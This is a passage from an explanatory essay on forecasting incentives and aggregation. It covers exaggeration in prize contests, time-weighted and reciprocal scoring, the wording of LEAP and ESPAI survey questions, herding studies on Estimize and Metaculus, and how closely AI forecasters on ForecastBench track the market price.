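Suppose a contest has one question and one prize, which goes to the most accurate forecaster. A hundred rivals all report 10%, which is the true probability. If Ben also reports 10%, everyone ties and he has about a 1% chance of winning the random draw that breaks the tie. If he reports 30%, his forecast is worse, but he wins whenever the event happens, which is 10% of the time. He would do better still with 9%, which beats all his rivals in the 90% of cases where the event doesn't happen.

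His rivals can work this out too. Suppose they all believe the probability is 10%, but 91 people end up reporting 0% and the other ten report 100%. Each then has about a 1% chance of winning, and nobody can improve their chances by changing their forecast. The mean forecast is 9.9%, but the median is zero. A reader might mistake the ten who reported 100% for convinced dissenters, though they hold the same belief as everyone else.

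*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their score under a proper scoring rule should typically exaggerate toward zero or one. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Suppose Ben thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and expects Chloe to report 90%. If he reports 80%, he beats her only if the event doesn't happen, which he thinks is 20% likely. If he reports 95%, he beats her if it does happen, which he thinks is 80% likely. In this case, exaggerating makes the two seem to agree more than they do, because their forecasts differ by 5 points instead of 10.

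Some contestants choose their forecasts partly by predicting what their rivals will submit. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results, told the organizers that he had modeled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Exaggeration helps forecasters less when a contest has more questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one forecaster knew the true odds and faced 30 rivals. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest, 16.2% when distorting one answer and 17.3% when distorting two. Beyond about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less. But in a separate simulation with ten yes-or-no questions, the forecasters who reached the top five most often were skilled ones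 who took their answer closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached the top five less often than lucky unskilled ones.

Metaculus divides a tournament's prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, provided the total is positive. A person with twice the points therefore gets four times the money, and an even chance of 0 or 40 points is worth about twice as much as a certain 20. Metaculus considers this "essentially proper" if the tournament has enough independent questions, because good and bad luck then cancel out. But questions about AI are often related. If progress speeds up, a dozen of them may resolve the same way, and someone who has bet on rapid progress in all of them has in effect made one large bet. Metaculus reduces the weight of highly correlated questions, which should limit the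 problem.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on how their score compares with the others' average. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) had used the same comparison to set payments that encourage honest forecasts. Under the lottery, Ben in the example with Chloe would expect a 50.5% chance of winning if he reported 80% and a 49.4% chance if he reported 95%.

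A single lottery rewards honest forecasts but picks the winner almost at random. Witkowski and colleagues therefore also proposed holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, this almost always picks the best forecaster. It encourages honesty only if learning about one event would not change forecasters' views of another, which is rarely true of questions about AI. Sempere and Lawsen add that a lottery may not help if forecasters care more about their rank than about the money.

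Exaggeration can even make the crowd more accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which forecasters have both shared and private information. In that model, the simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than the simple average of honest ones. Averaging honest forecasts gives too much weight to shared information, and forecasters partly correct for this when they exaggerate their private information. But an organizer can make a similar correction to honest forecasts by combining them with a better method than a simple average.

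### Credit for being early

A forecaster who disagrees with the crowd and turns out to be right is more useful than one who joins the crowd at the end. An ordinary Brier score does not always reflect this difference. If a platform averages a person's errors only over the days when they had a forecast in place, people can wait for better information without a penalty.

In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that gives later errors more weight and treats days without a forecast as if the person had given every outcome the same probability. In the version they recommend, the weight rises by the same amount each day, so the tenth day counts ten times as much as the first.

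For example, suppose a question stays open for ten days and the event then happens. Ana forecasts 80% from the first day. Ben says nothing for five days and then forecasts 80%. Chloe forecasts 20% for five days and then switches to 80%. Lower scores are better:

| Scoring method | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over days with a forecast | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| All days count equally, silence counts as 50% | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
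| Later days count more, silence counts as 50% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The recommended rule rewards Ana for forecasting early only because it penalizes silence. The extra weight on later days reduces her lead over the other two. Schuler and colleagues defend this weighting because forecasting usually becomes easier as information arrives, so late errors are stronger evidence of poor forecasting. They argue that if someone is right at first and wrong at the end, the early success was probably luck. Their score therefore suits a dissenter who was right all along but heavily penalizes one who fails to update when the evidence changes.

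Schuler and colleagues tested the scoring rule on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. Superforecasters got better scores under this rule than under the alternatives, which was a main reason for recommending it. That reasoning is somewhat circular because it assumes that a good score should favor superforecasters. They also found that training in probability and working in teams may not improve foresight as they define it, although earlier research found that both make forecasts more accurate.

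Scores averaged over time can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs when one answer can arrive sooner than the other. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw on the public platform Good Judgment Open. In their example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving as yes within two weeks, and otherwise stays open for a year and resolves as no. The platform averaged errors over the time the question was open, so the first two weeks would make up the whole score after an early yes but only a twenty-sixth of it after a no. A forecaster who believed the chance was 10% would get the best expected score by reporting 74% during those weeks. The company behind the platform replied that it already knew about the problem and that its superforecasters used a separate platform with a proper scoring rule. Metaculus avoids the flaw by counting the days between an early resolution and the planned closing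 date as zeros.

A question that asks whether AGI will arrive by a certain date can resolve yes at any time but no only at the deadline. Even a proper scoring rule doesn't ensure honest forecasts on such a question if forecasters care less about points they will receive years later. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on a question about antitrust suits against technology companies, which had years left to run. A yes would bring the forecaster many points, while a no would come so late that they probably wouldn't care anymore. Anyone who thinks this way about AGI has a reason to predict it too early. On questions about human extinction, the incentive is to forecast too low, because nobody could collect points for having predicted it. Someone who cared only about points would always answer 0%.

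### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

When nobody can check an answer for decades, organizers can reward people for predicting what other good forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing accurate forecasters into separate groups and paying each person by how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The results can be ready within days.

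The method is meant to encourage honesty, although it may sound like a direct reward for herding. If Ana expects the other group to work hard and judge well, her best guess about the truth is also her best guess about their answer. She cannot copy their forecasts because she cannot see them.

The method has other stable outcomes, though. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their numbers match. They could answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. If all three choose the same number, none of them gains by changing. Only 500 million remains stable if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the modeling, and if anyone who does it expects the others to reach the same result. The second condition is doubtful for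 AGI, since people who have studied the question closely still disagree by decades.

Karger and colleagues list several ways the method could fail. Forecasters might be lazy or collude with friends in the other group, though organizers can partly guard against both. Dissenters may also have an incentive to misreport their views. If Ana thinks the others are biased, she earns more by predicting their bias than by reporting her own view. Karger and colleagues reply that she has no reason to expect bias from people with strong records. But superforecasters built their records mostly on questions that were settled within two years, and Ana may reasonably doubt that they are as good at predicting AGI.

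Ana may also know something that the other group doesn't, in which case she scores best by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But if they all read the same few reports, their chances are not independent, and the whole team may well miss it.

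The evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from questions whose answers were soon known. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the two prize groups did about equally well, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which also accounted for people's stated uncertainty, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters.

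This shows that predicting good forecasters' answers can work almost as well as predicting events when those forecasters are accurate. It does not test what happens when they share a large error. A shared error shifts both groups' forecasts equally, so it doesn't change the gap between them. In the earlier example of 100 forecasters whose average typically misses the true date by more than five years, a second group with the same shared error would usually finish within about a year of the first, so everyone would receive an excellent reciprocal score.

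In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call such methods a "silver standard" and recommend trusting them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help to predict events that can be checked. They also propose pairing each long-range question with a question about what another group will predict. Forecasters would get some feedback immediately, and researchers could later check whether people who predicted the other group well also predicted events well.

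The XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the participants best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, both from AI and from every other source.

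This might mean that the lower estimates are more accurate. People who can predict their opponents' views may have understood more of the arguments, and in the experiment with quick answers, trying to predict good forecasters led to accurate forecasts. But the pattern could also arise if nobody knew anything about the risks. Suppose eight of ten participants put a risk at 1% and the other two put it at 10%, and each assumes that everyone else agrees with them. The eight predict the group's median perfectly and the two are far off. If eight had said 10% and two 1%, those with the higher estimate would have looked more skilled. More than half of the XPT's participants were superforecasters, who generally gave low estimates, so this effect may explain part of the result.

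Participants with good records do not all give low estimates, either. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that the forecasting group Samotsvety and Metaculus had both done very well in a separate competition and put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did, but warned that this was a very small sample. The Forecasting Research Institute said it was still testing whether skill at predicting others' forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting.

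### What LEAP's 23% meant

The institute's LEAP survey settles some questions, including the one about AGI, by the panelists' own later opinion, a method called intersubjective resolution. This lets the institute score forecasts about matters that have no agreed measure, but it also makes the answers easy to misread.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from 339 experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the rapid one, AI writes novels that deserve a Pulitzer Prize. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that panelists had to forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario as the best match, rather than how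 likely each scenario was.

The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, while a footnote described the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. The EA Forum writer titotal, who credits Yarrow Bouchard with spotting the mistake, explained why the three versions of the question have different answers.

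Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid and with 20% probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If the panel were instead wrong 10% of the time in either case, the chance would be about 28%, still higher than the expert's 23%.

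LEAP's actual question was about a share of the panelists. If the expert expects 90% of them to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% when it isn't, the average share is again 36%, which is the best answer under squared error, the rule LEAP uses. If LEAP scored people by the size of their error without squaring it, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. As titotal pointed out, survey participants are unlikely to work this out.

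The same calculation, run in reverse, shows what beliefs could have produced the published figure. If every expert answered exactly as asked and expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% when it isn't, an average answer of 23% would mean that they put the chance of rapid progress at only about 4%. If they instead expected a more cautious panel, with shares of 60% and 5%, the same answer would mean a chance of about 33%. The published number could therefore make experts seem either more or less confident in rapid progress than they are.

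Some panelists probably misread the question and gave their own probability. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had done this. The question, including its descriptions of the scenarios, was three and a half pages long and did not repeat at the end what people had to estimate. The institute's original description was correct for anyone who made this mistake, but nobody knows how many did.

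Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's researchers, defended asking panelists to predict the panel's answers. He argued that even if a stubborn panelist will say progress was rapid whatever happens, it is still useful to ask him what his colleagues will say, because this separates his view from the panel's and gives researchers an answer they can reward for accuracy. The team also pointed out that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a question about the world alone might never be scorable.

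titotal accepted that scorable questions are valuable but doubted that one question could separate Bob's view from everyone else's. Someone who answers 50% might trust the panel completely and think rapid progress is as likely as not. Someone else might give the same answer because they think the panelists will choose at random.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the discussion thread where readers had raised the problem. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the results because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal agreed that a flaw in one of 18 questions did not invalidate the rest, but considered this question especially important because it came closest to asking whether AI would soon transform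 the world.

titotal proposed asking panelists directly for their own probability of each scenario and adding at least one question that could be scored. The second question could be how likely the panel is to choose each scenario, or how many panelists would recognize rapid progress if it happened. With both kinds of answer, readers could see what panelists believe about AI, and researchers could still reward them for accuracy. Such pairs of answers are also what "surprisingly popular" aggregation uses, since it looks for views that are more common than people predicted.

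The Forecasting Research Institute used clearer wording in LEAP's 2026 question about AGI. Panelists no longer had to predict a share, but they still had to predict when most of their colleagues would agree that AGI exists. If a panelist expects AGI in 2035 and thinks most of the panel will take another five years to recognize it, she should answer 2040. If she thinks they will declare it too soon, she should name a year before 2035. She can be right about AI and still score poorly because she misjudged the panel.

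## What happens when forecasters can see the crowd's forecast

People who see the crowd's forecast before making their own usually become more accurate, but the average of their forecasts can become less accurate. The best evidence again comes from forecasts of company earnings, because researchers have hidden the crowd's forecast from some people at random.

### Better forecasters, worse average

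Suppose a company will earn 50 cents a share. Ben's research suggests 40 cents, Chloe's suggests 48 and David's suggests 62. If they forecast without seeing one another's numbers, they miss by 8 cents on average, but the average of their forecasts is exactly right.

Now suppose they forecast in turn, and each moves halfway from their own estimate to the average of the forecasts so far. Ben says 40 cents, Chloe says 44 and David says 52. Their individual forecasts miss by only 6 cents on average, but the average of the three is now 45.3 cents, almost 5 cents too low. Ben's error has pulled down the other two forecasts, and David has held back half of the information that would have offset it.

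*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied forecasts for 2,147 earnings announcements from 2012 to 2015 on Estimize, a website where analysts, students and other volunteers forecast earnings per share. Each company's page showed the consensus of Wall Street analysts, the Estimize consensus and the forecasts of individual users. The site recorded who had opened the page before forecasting, so the study could compare people who had looked with those who had not. The average forecast of those who had not looked was closer to the actual earnings 59% of the time, although the individual forecasts of those who had looked had the lower average squared error in 54% of cases. Looking made people's forecasts more alike, and this loss of variety usually outweighed the gain in individual accuracy.

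People who look at the crowd's forecast may differ from people who don't, for instance because they have done less research. Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen people, who could still see the Wall Street consensus. Da and Huang paired each of these blind forecasts with one made at about the same time by someone who could see both. Individual blind forecasts were slightly less accurate, by about a fifth of a cent, but their average was more accurate than the average of the other forecasts for 62 of the 103 announcements (60%). Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, whereas a standard sign test gives about 0.02, which is weaker but still reasonable evidence.

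The size of the benefit is less clear. In a pilot with 13 stocks, users made a blind forecast, then saw the crowd's forecasts and could revise their own. The average of the blind forecasts beat the average of the revised ones on ten stocks, lost on two and tied on one. But most of the wins were tiny, such as a hundredth of a cent for Apple, while the loss on Gilead was almost three cents. Over all 13 stocks, the gains and losses canceled almost exactly. Users who didn't revise had the same forecast in both averages, which limited how far the two could differ.

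Because of these results, Estimize changed its design in November 2015 so that users can't see other people's forecasts until they have made their own. For the same stocks, its consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time in the year after the change. This comparison is not randomized, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. The improvement was largest for announcements with ten or fewer forecasts, from 55% to 64%, compared with 62% to 67% for those with more than 30.

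Da and Huang call the effect herding, but their estimates imply that Estimize users who had looked at the page showing the crowd's forecast still gave their own information about 18% more weight than was best for their own accuracy. People can therefore make an average worse by updating legitimately on the crowd's forecast, even when they update too little.

Some users influenced the consensus much more than others. Da and Huang measured influence with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A user counted as influential if many people viewed their forecasts, especially people who were influential themselves. Influential users were no more accurate than the rest, but the final consensus tended to move toward their forecasts. When these users were optimistic about a company whose share price was falling, the consensus became less accurate.

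A person who wants to make the best forecast they can should therefore look at the crowd's forecast. An organizer who plans to average the forecasts should collect them before showing anyone the crowd's forecast. Organizers can serve both purposes by asking each person for one forecast before they see the crowd's and another after.

### When social information helps

Experiments outside finance have had mixed results on whether a group's average improves when people see one another's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked people factual questions and let some of them revise after seeing the group's average or everyone's answers. The answers moved closer together, but the group did not become more accurate. After these revisions, the truth more often lay near the edge of the range, so anyone who took the narrow range as a sign of certainty would have trusted it too much.

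In a study of 34 groups of 40 people, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that communication made the average estimate more accurate when everyone was equally influential. When a few people occupied prominent positions, the group's accuracy depended on how accurate those few were.

Even when everyone has equal influence, communication can improve the average if the people who know most move least. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 70, 90 and 98, which average 86. If all three move halfway toward the average, it stays at 86. If the person who guessed 98 knows the subject well and refuses to move, the average rises to 88. If instead the person who guessed 70 refuses to move, it falls to about 83. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) proposes using differences in how much people move to get better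 estimates from groups that share a bias. The method would fail if the people who moved least were merely overconfident.

Equal influence alone does not explain why the two experiments disagree, because everyone in Lorenz and colleagues' groups also saw the same information. The group's first estimates also matter. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of having a few prominent people depends on how those estimates are distributed.

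For example, if the truth is 100 and five people guess 70, 80, 90, 110 and 900, the average is 250. Each of the first four guesses is closer to the truth than the average, so a group that follows one person chosen at random will probably improve. If the guesses are 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, the average is right, and following one person can only make the group's forecast worse. One forecaster who says AGI will arrive in 2900 would distort an average date just as the guess of 900 does here. Metaculus and LEAP use medians, which such a forecast hardly affects, so their users have less to gain from following a prominent forecaster.

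The way a website displays the crowd's answer can also make some people more influential than others. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected about 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions from 1,707 people online. They randomly assigned participants to see no other answers, the three most recent answers, three answers from the most confident people, or the crowd's answer so far. The crowd's answer was shown as the median for numerical questions and as a list of the most popular answers for multiple-choice questions.

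Only seeing the crowd's answer had a clear effect. When people saw it, the crowd got 67% of multiple-choice questions right, compared with 72% when they saw nothing. On numerical questions, the crowd's final answer beat 63% of the answers people had given alone, down from 66%. But its average error fell from 22% of the true value to 19%. A few very large errors can dominate such an average, which may explain why the crowd did better on this measure and worse on the other.

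The damage came from poor early answers. The first three people to answer each question saw no one else's answers, so the quality of the starting point depended on chance. When it was poor, later participants who saw the crowd's running median did not correct the error, while those who saw only recent or confident answers did. A running median thus gives the earliest respondents some of the influence that prominent people had in Becker and colleagues' groups.

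Only five of the experiment's 50 topics concerned future events, and none of its questions resembled a forecast that people revise for years. Metaculus gives recent forecasts extra weight, which should help the crowd's forecast recover from a bad start, but less so if the recent forecasters began from the old median.

### Two tests for herding

Most forecasting platforms do not randomly hide the crowd's forecast from some users, so researchers have to look for herding in the forecasts themselves. One test, which Guedj and Bouchaud applied to earnings forecasts, compares how much forecasters differ with how wrong they turn out to be. Suppose 50 people answer each of many questions, and their forecasts typically differ from the average by 10 points. If their errors were independent, the average would typically miss the best available probability by only about 1.4 points. If events that the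 crowd gives a 70% chance happen only half the time, the crowd is off by 20 points, far more than independent errors could explain.

As with earnings forecasts, this shows a shared error but does not prove that forecasters copied each other, because they may all have trusted the same polls. The opposite result does not rule out herding either, because forecasters may split into two camps and herd within each, which would keep the overall spread wide.

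The other test is whether forecasts cluster around the displayed number. If Metaculus shows 30% and many new forecasts fall between 29% and 31%, some people may have copied the displayed forecast. But forecasts are usually common near the median anyway, people like round numbers, and two people who know the same base rate may independently arrive at 30%.

A stronger version of this test is to track whether the clustered forecasts move when the displayed median does. If the median rises from 30% to 34% on a day without news and the cluster moves with it, shared evidence is a poor explanation for the clustering. The forecasters may still have been right to defer to the crowd.

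On Metaculus, forecasts made before the community prediction is revealed can be compared with those made after. If people herd, forecasts should bunch around the median soon after it appears. However, the later forecasters have newer information and may be different people. Randomly assigning whether forecasters can see the crowd's forecast, as on Estimize, solves both problems.

Estimize hides the crowd's forecast from each person until they submit their own, whereas Metaculus hides it from everyone for a fixed initial period. Nearly everyone who forecasts on a long-running AGI question arrives after that period, so only Estimize's method would collect blind forecasts from them. Even these would not be fully independent, since many people will have seen the Metaculus median quoted elsewhere.

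### What copying the crowd earns on ForecastBench

Forecasters would sometimes do better if they copied the crowd's forecast more. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. For these questions, forecasters see the crowd's probability, or "market price", as it stood ten days before their own forecasts are due.

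In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on these questions. The institute considered the questions an especially good test because they often require judgment about unusual, one-off events.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines how much these forecasters improve on the market price they can see. Dominus, a pseudonymous writer on a forecasting forum, analyzed 423,396 forecasts whose outcomes were known by August 2026. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 13 entries would appear significantly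 more accurate by chance even if all 527 were only as good as the price.

ForecastBench compares the 442 forecasters with the price on the day their forecasts were due, although Dominus writes that they did worse than the price they were shown. The later price is harder to beat because it includes ten more days of news. On questions where both prices are known, its average squared error was 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the earlier price.

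Dominus also worked out what someone would score by submitting the older price unchanged. ForecastBench reports results on a scale where 100 is perfect and someone who always says 50% gets about 50:

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, price hidden | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, price shown | 68.1 |
| The price shown to forecasters | 70.9 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
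| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from a controlled comparison where the same models answered the same questions with and without the price. Seeing the price improved their scores in 29 of 30 runs, just as seeing the crowd's forecast made individual forecasts more accurate on Estimize. But the models would have scored higher still by repeating the price exactly, so their changes to it made their forecasts worse on average. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than someone who copied the price they had seen.

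The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above the copied price, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above it. The superforecasters' lead is based on 57 questions that 39 people answered in July 2024. Their median forecast had an average squared error of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the newer price. Tested separately, both leads are unlikely to be luck (p = 0.017 for the superforecasters and 0.004 for Cassi). Dominus considers separate tests fair because other people had already singled out these two. Neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests, so the evidence that anyone on ForecastBench beats the crowd is suggestive at best.

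The superforecasters and the AI systems also answered different questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Dominus adds that the published scores shift as new questions resolve. The superforecasters' score fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts had not changed.

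Many entries look like copies of the market price. Of the 531 sets of forecasts with enough questions, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with it, and one leading anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of it 67% of the time. Dominus warns that this does not prove copying. On half of the market questions, the price was within five points of 0% or 100%, so any good forecaster would often have been close to it. Some systems may also have looked up a newer price themselves.

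An accurate forecast is of little use to someone who already knows the market price unless it adds new information. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measured how much forecasts added over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It found that leading language models added almost no information and that larger models did no better. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models. The paper is a company preprint, and its human evidence comes from the same summer as Dominus's.

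### AI forecasters and shared errors

AI forecasters have become good enough that many people will want to consult them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported in November that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In Metaculus's tournaments, the team of leading bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026, according to Wilson, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. If thousands of people consult the same few models, those people's forecasts may become more alike even if they never see a community prediction.

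Asking several models may not help much if they all make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast 568 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Under the formula for correlated errors, three forecasters with this correlation are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

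That figure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models faced the same outcomes. Suppose two people who know nothing about a set of events independently give each event a probability, typically within about 10 points of 50%. If half the events happen, both people will be about 50 points too low on those and about 50 points too high on the rest. Their errors will correlate at about 0.96, even though neither influenced the other and they share no mistaken belief. A better measure would compare each model's forecast with the best probability anyone could have given at the time.

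Spiro also looked for signs that language models had distorted the Metaculus crowd. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Spiro compared the community prediction from before that month with the first one from February 2023 or later. The crowd had moved toward the forecasts the three models later gave, but it had also moved toward the truth. After adjusting for the movement toward the truth, Spiro found that the crowd had moved only about 0.2 points toward the models for every 10 points that separated it from them, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

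The models may still influence the crowd, since the test could easily have missed it. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated, and it covered little more than the first two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have relied on it much. The three models were also considerably less accurate than Metaculus users, who therefore had good reason to ignore them. Now that AI systems match the best human forecasters, deferring to these systems is more sensible and probably more common.

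People and models can also share errors because they learned from the same sources. Before ChatGPT's launch, the models and the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of events on largely the same topics. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The overlap disappeared after the launch, but both results rest on only five topics, some with fewer than ten questions.

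Newer models still resemble one another. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The forecasts of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were very similar, while those of Grok 4 and a model trained specifically for forecasting differed more. The researchers then tried every combination of five forecasts, with at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from the specialized model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

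Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it hurt the team most. The best team without Grok scored 1.7 points lower, while excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. GPT-5 and Gemini could largely replace each other, but Grok had no close substitute. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions on which they scored it, and they gave no margins of error, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. They also measured how similar the models' forecasts were rather than their errors, and two models can make similar forecasts because both are right.

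Larger comparisons do find shared errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading advice from models that had no contact with one another, cites research by Kim and colleagues on more than 300 language models. The models' errors were substantially correlated, even between models from different companies. The correlation was strongest among the larger and more accurate models, so people who consult the best models are especially likely to get the same wrong answers.

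Adding more bots to a team soon stops improving its forecasts. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them, then compared the professionals with bot teams of different sizes. The best bot alone finished 4.5 points per question behind the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots finished about 2 points behind. Larger teams did worse, and did so again in summer. Metaculus attributes the spring result mainly to the weaker bots in the larger teams, and suggests combining strong bots that complement one another. The maker of the best open-source bot had already included Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with those of other models.

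Bots that produce similar forecasts could also shift the median that human forecasters see. Suppose 60 people give forecasts spread evenly from 20% to 80%, so their median is about 50%. If 40 bots built on the same model all forecast 30%, the combined median falls to about 30%. The bots move the displayed forecast by about 20 points, even though they are a minority and may add only one model's worth of information.

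On questions about AI, agreement between people and models is particularly weak evidence that they are right. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For instance, in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. If a person expects AGI late and several models agree, they may all be making the same mistake.

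## Why private answers to expert surveys are still not independent

The 2,778 researchers in the 2023 ESPAI survey answered alone, so they could not copy one another's forecasts, but their errors can still be correlated. A question may push everyone who reads it toward the same mistake, and the people who reply may resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of their field. These shared errors reduce the effective number of forecasters, just as copying does.

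### How wording moves everyone together

ESPAI's organizers randomly assigned respondents different versions of some questions to measure how much the wording mattered. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when machines could do every task, which produced the date of 2047, and asked 774 about every occupation, which produced 2116. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar beliefs, so the difference in questions must account for most of the 69-year gap.

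The questions differed in more than one word. Before the people in the occupations group gave a date for all jobs, they forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and they named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. They may have chosen a later date for the whole economy because they had just thought of a very difficult job. Only the tasks group read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know which difference matters most, but they found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022 as well.

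The answer format also affects the forecasts. A random half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by each of three fixed dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists their raw answers. For machines that can do every task, the median respondent who gave years expected a 50% chance within 20 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years.

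A larger sample would not fix this. Suppose that individual dates have a standard deviation of 20 years and that 857 people, half of the 1,714, use each format. The average date in each half then has a sampling error of about 0.7 years. But after Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the dates from the two formats were 17 years apart, about 25 times that sampling error. At least one half must therefore share an error of many years, though its members never spoke to one another. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

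Wording affects estimates of risk too. In the same survey, 1,321 people gave the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another 661 gave the probability that this will happen because humans cannot control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Yet the median was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%. The gap between the means is more than twice its standard error, and the medians were also 10% and 5% in 2022. Describing how a disaster would happen probably made it easier to imagine.

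### Numbers and scenarios in the question

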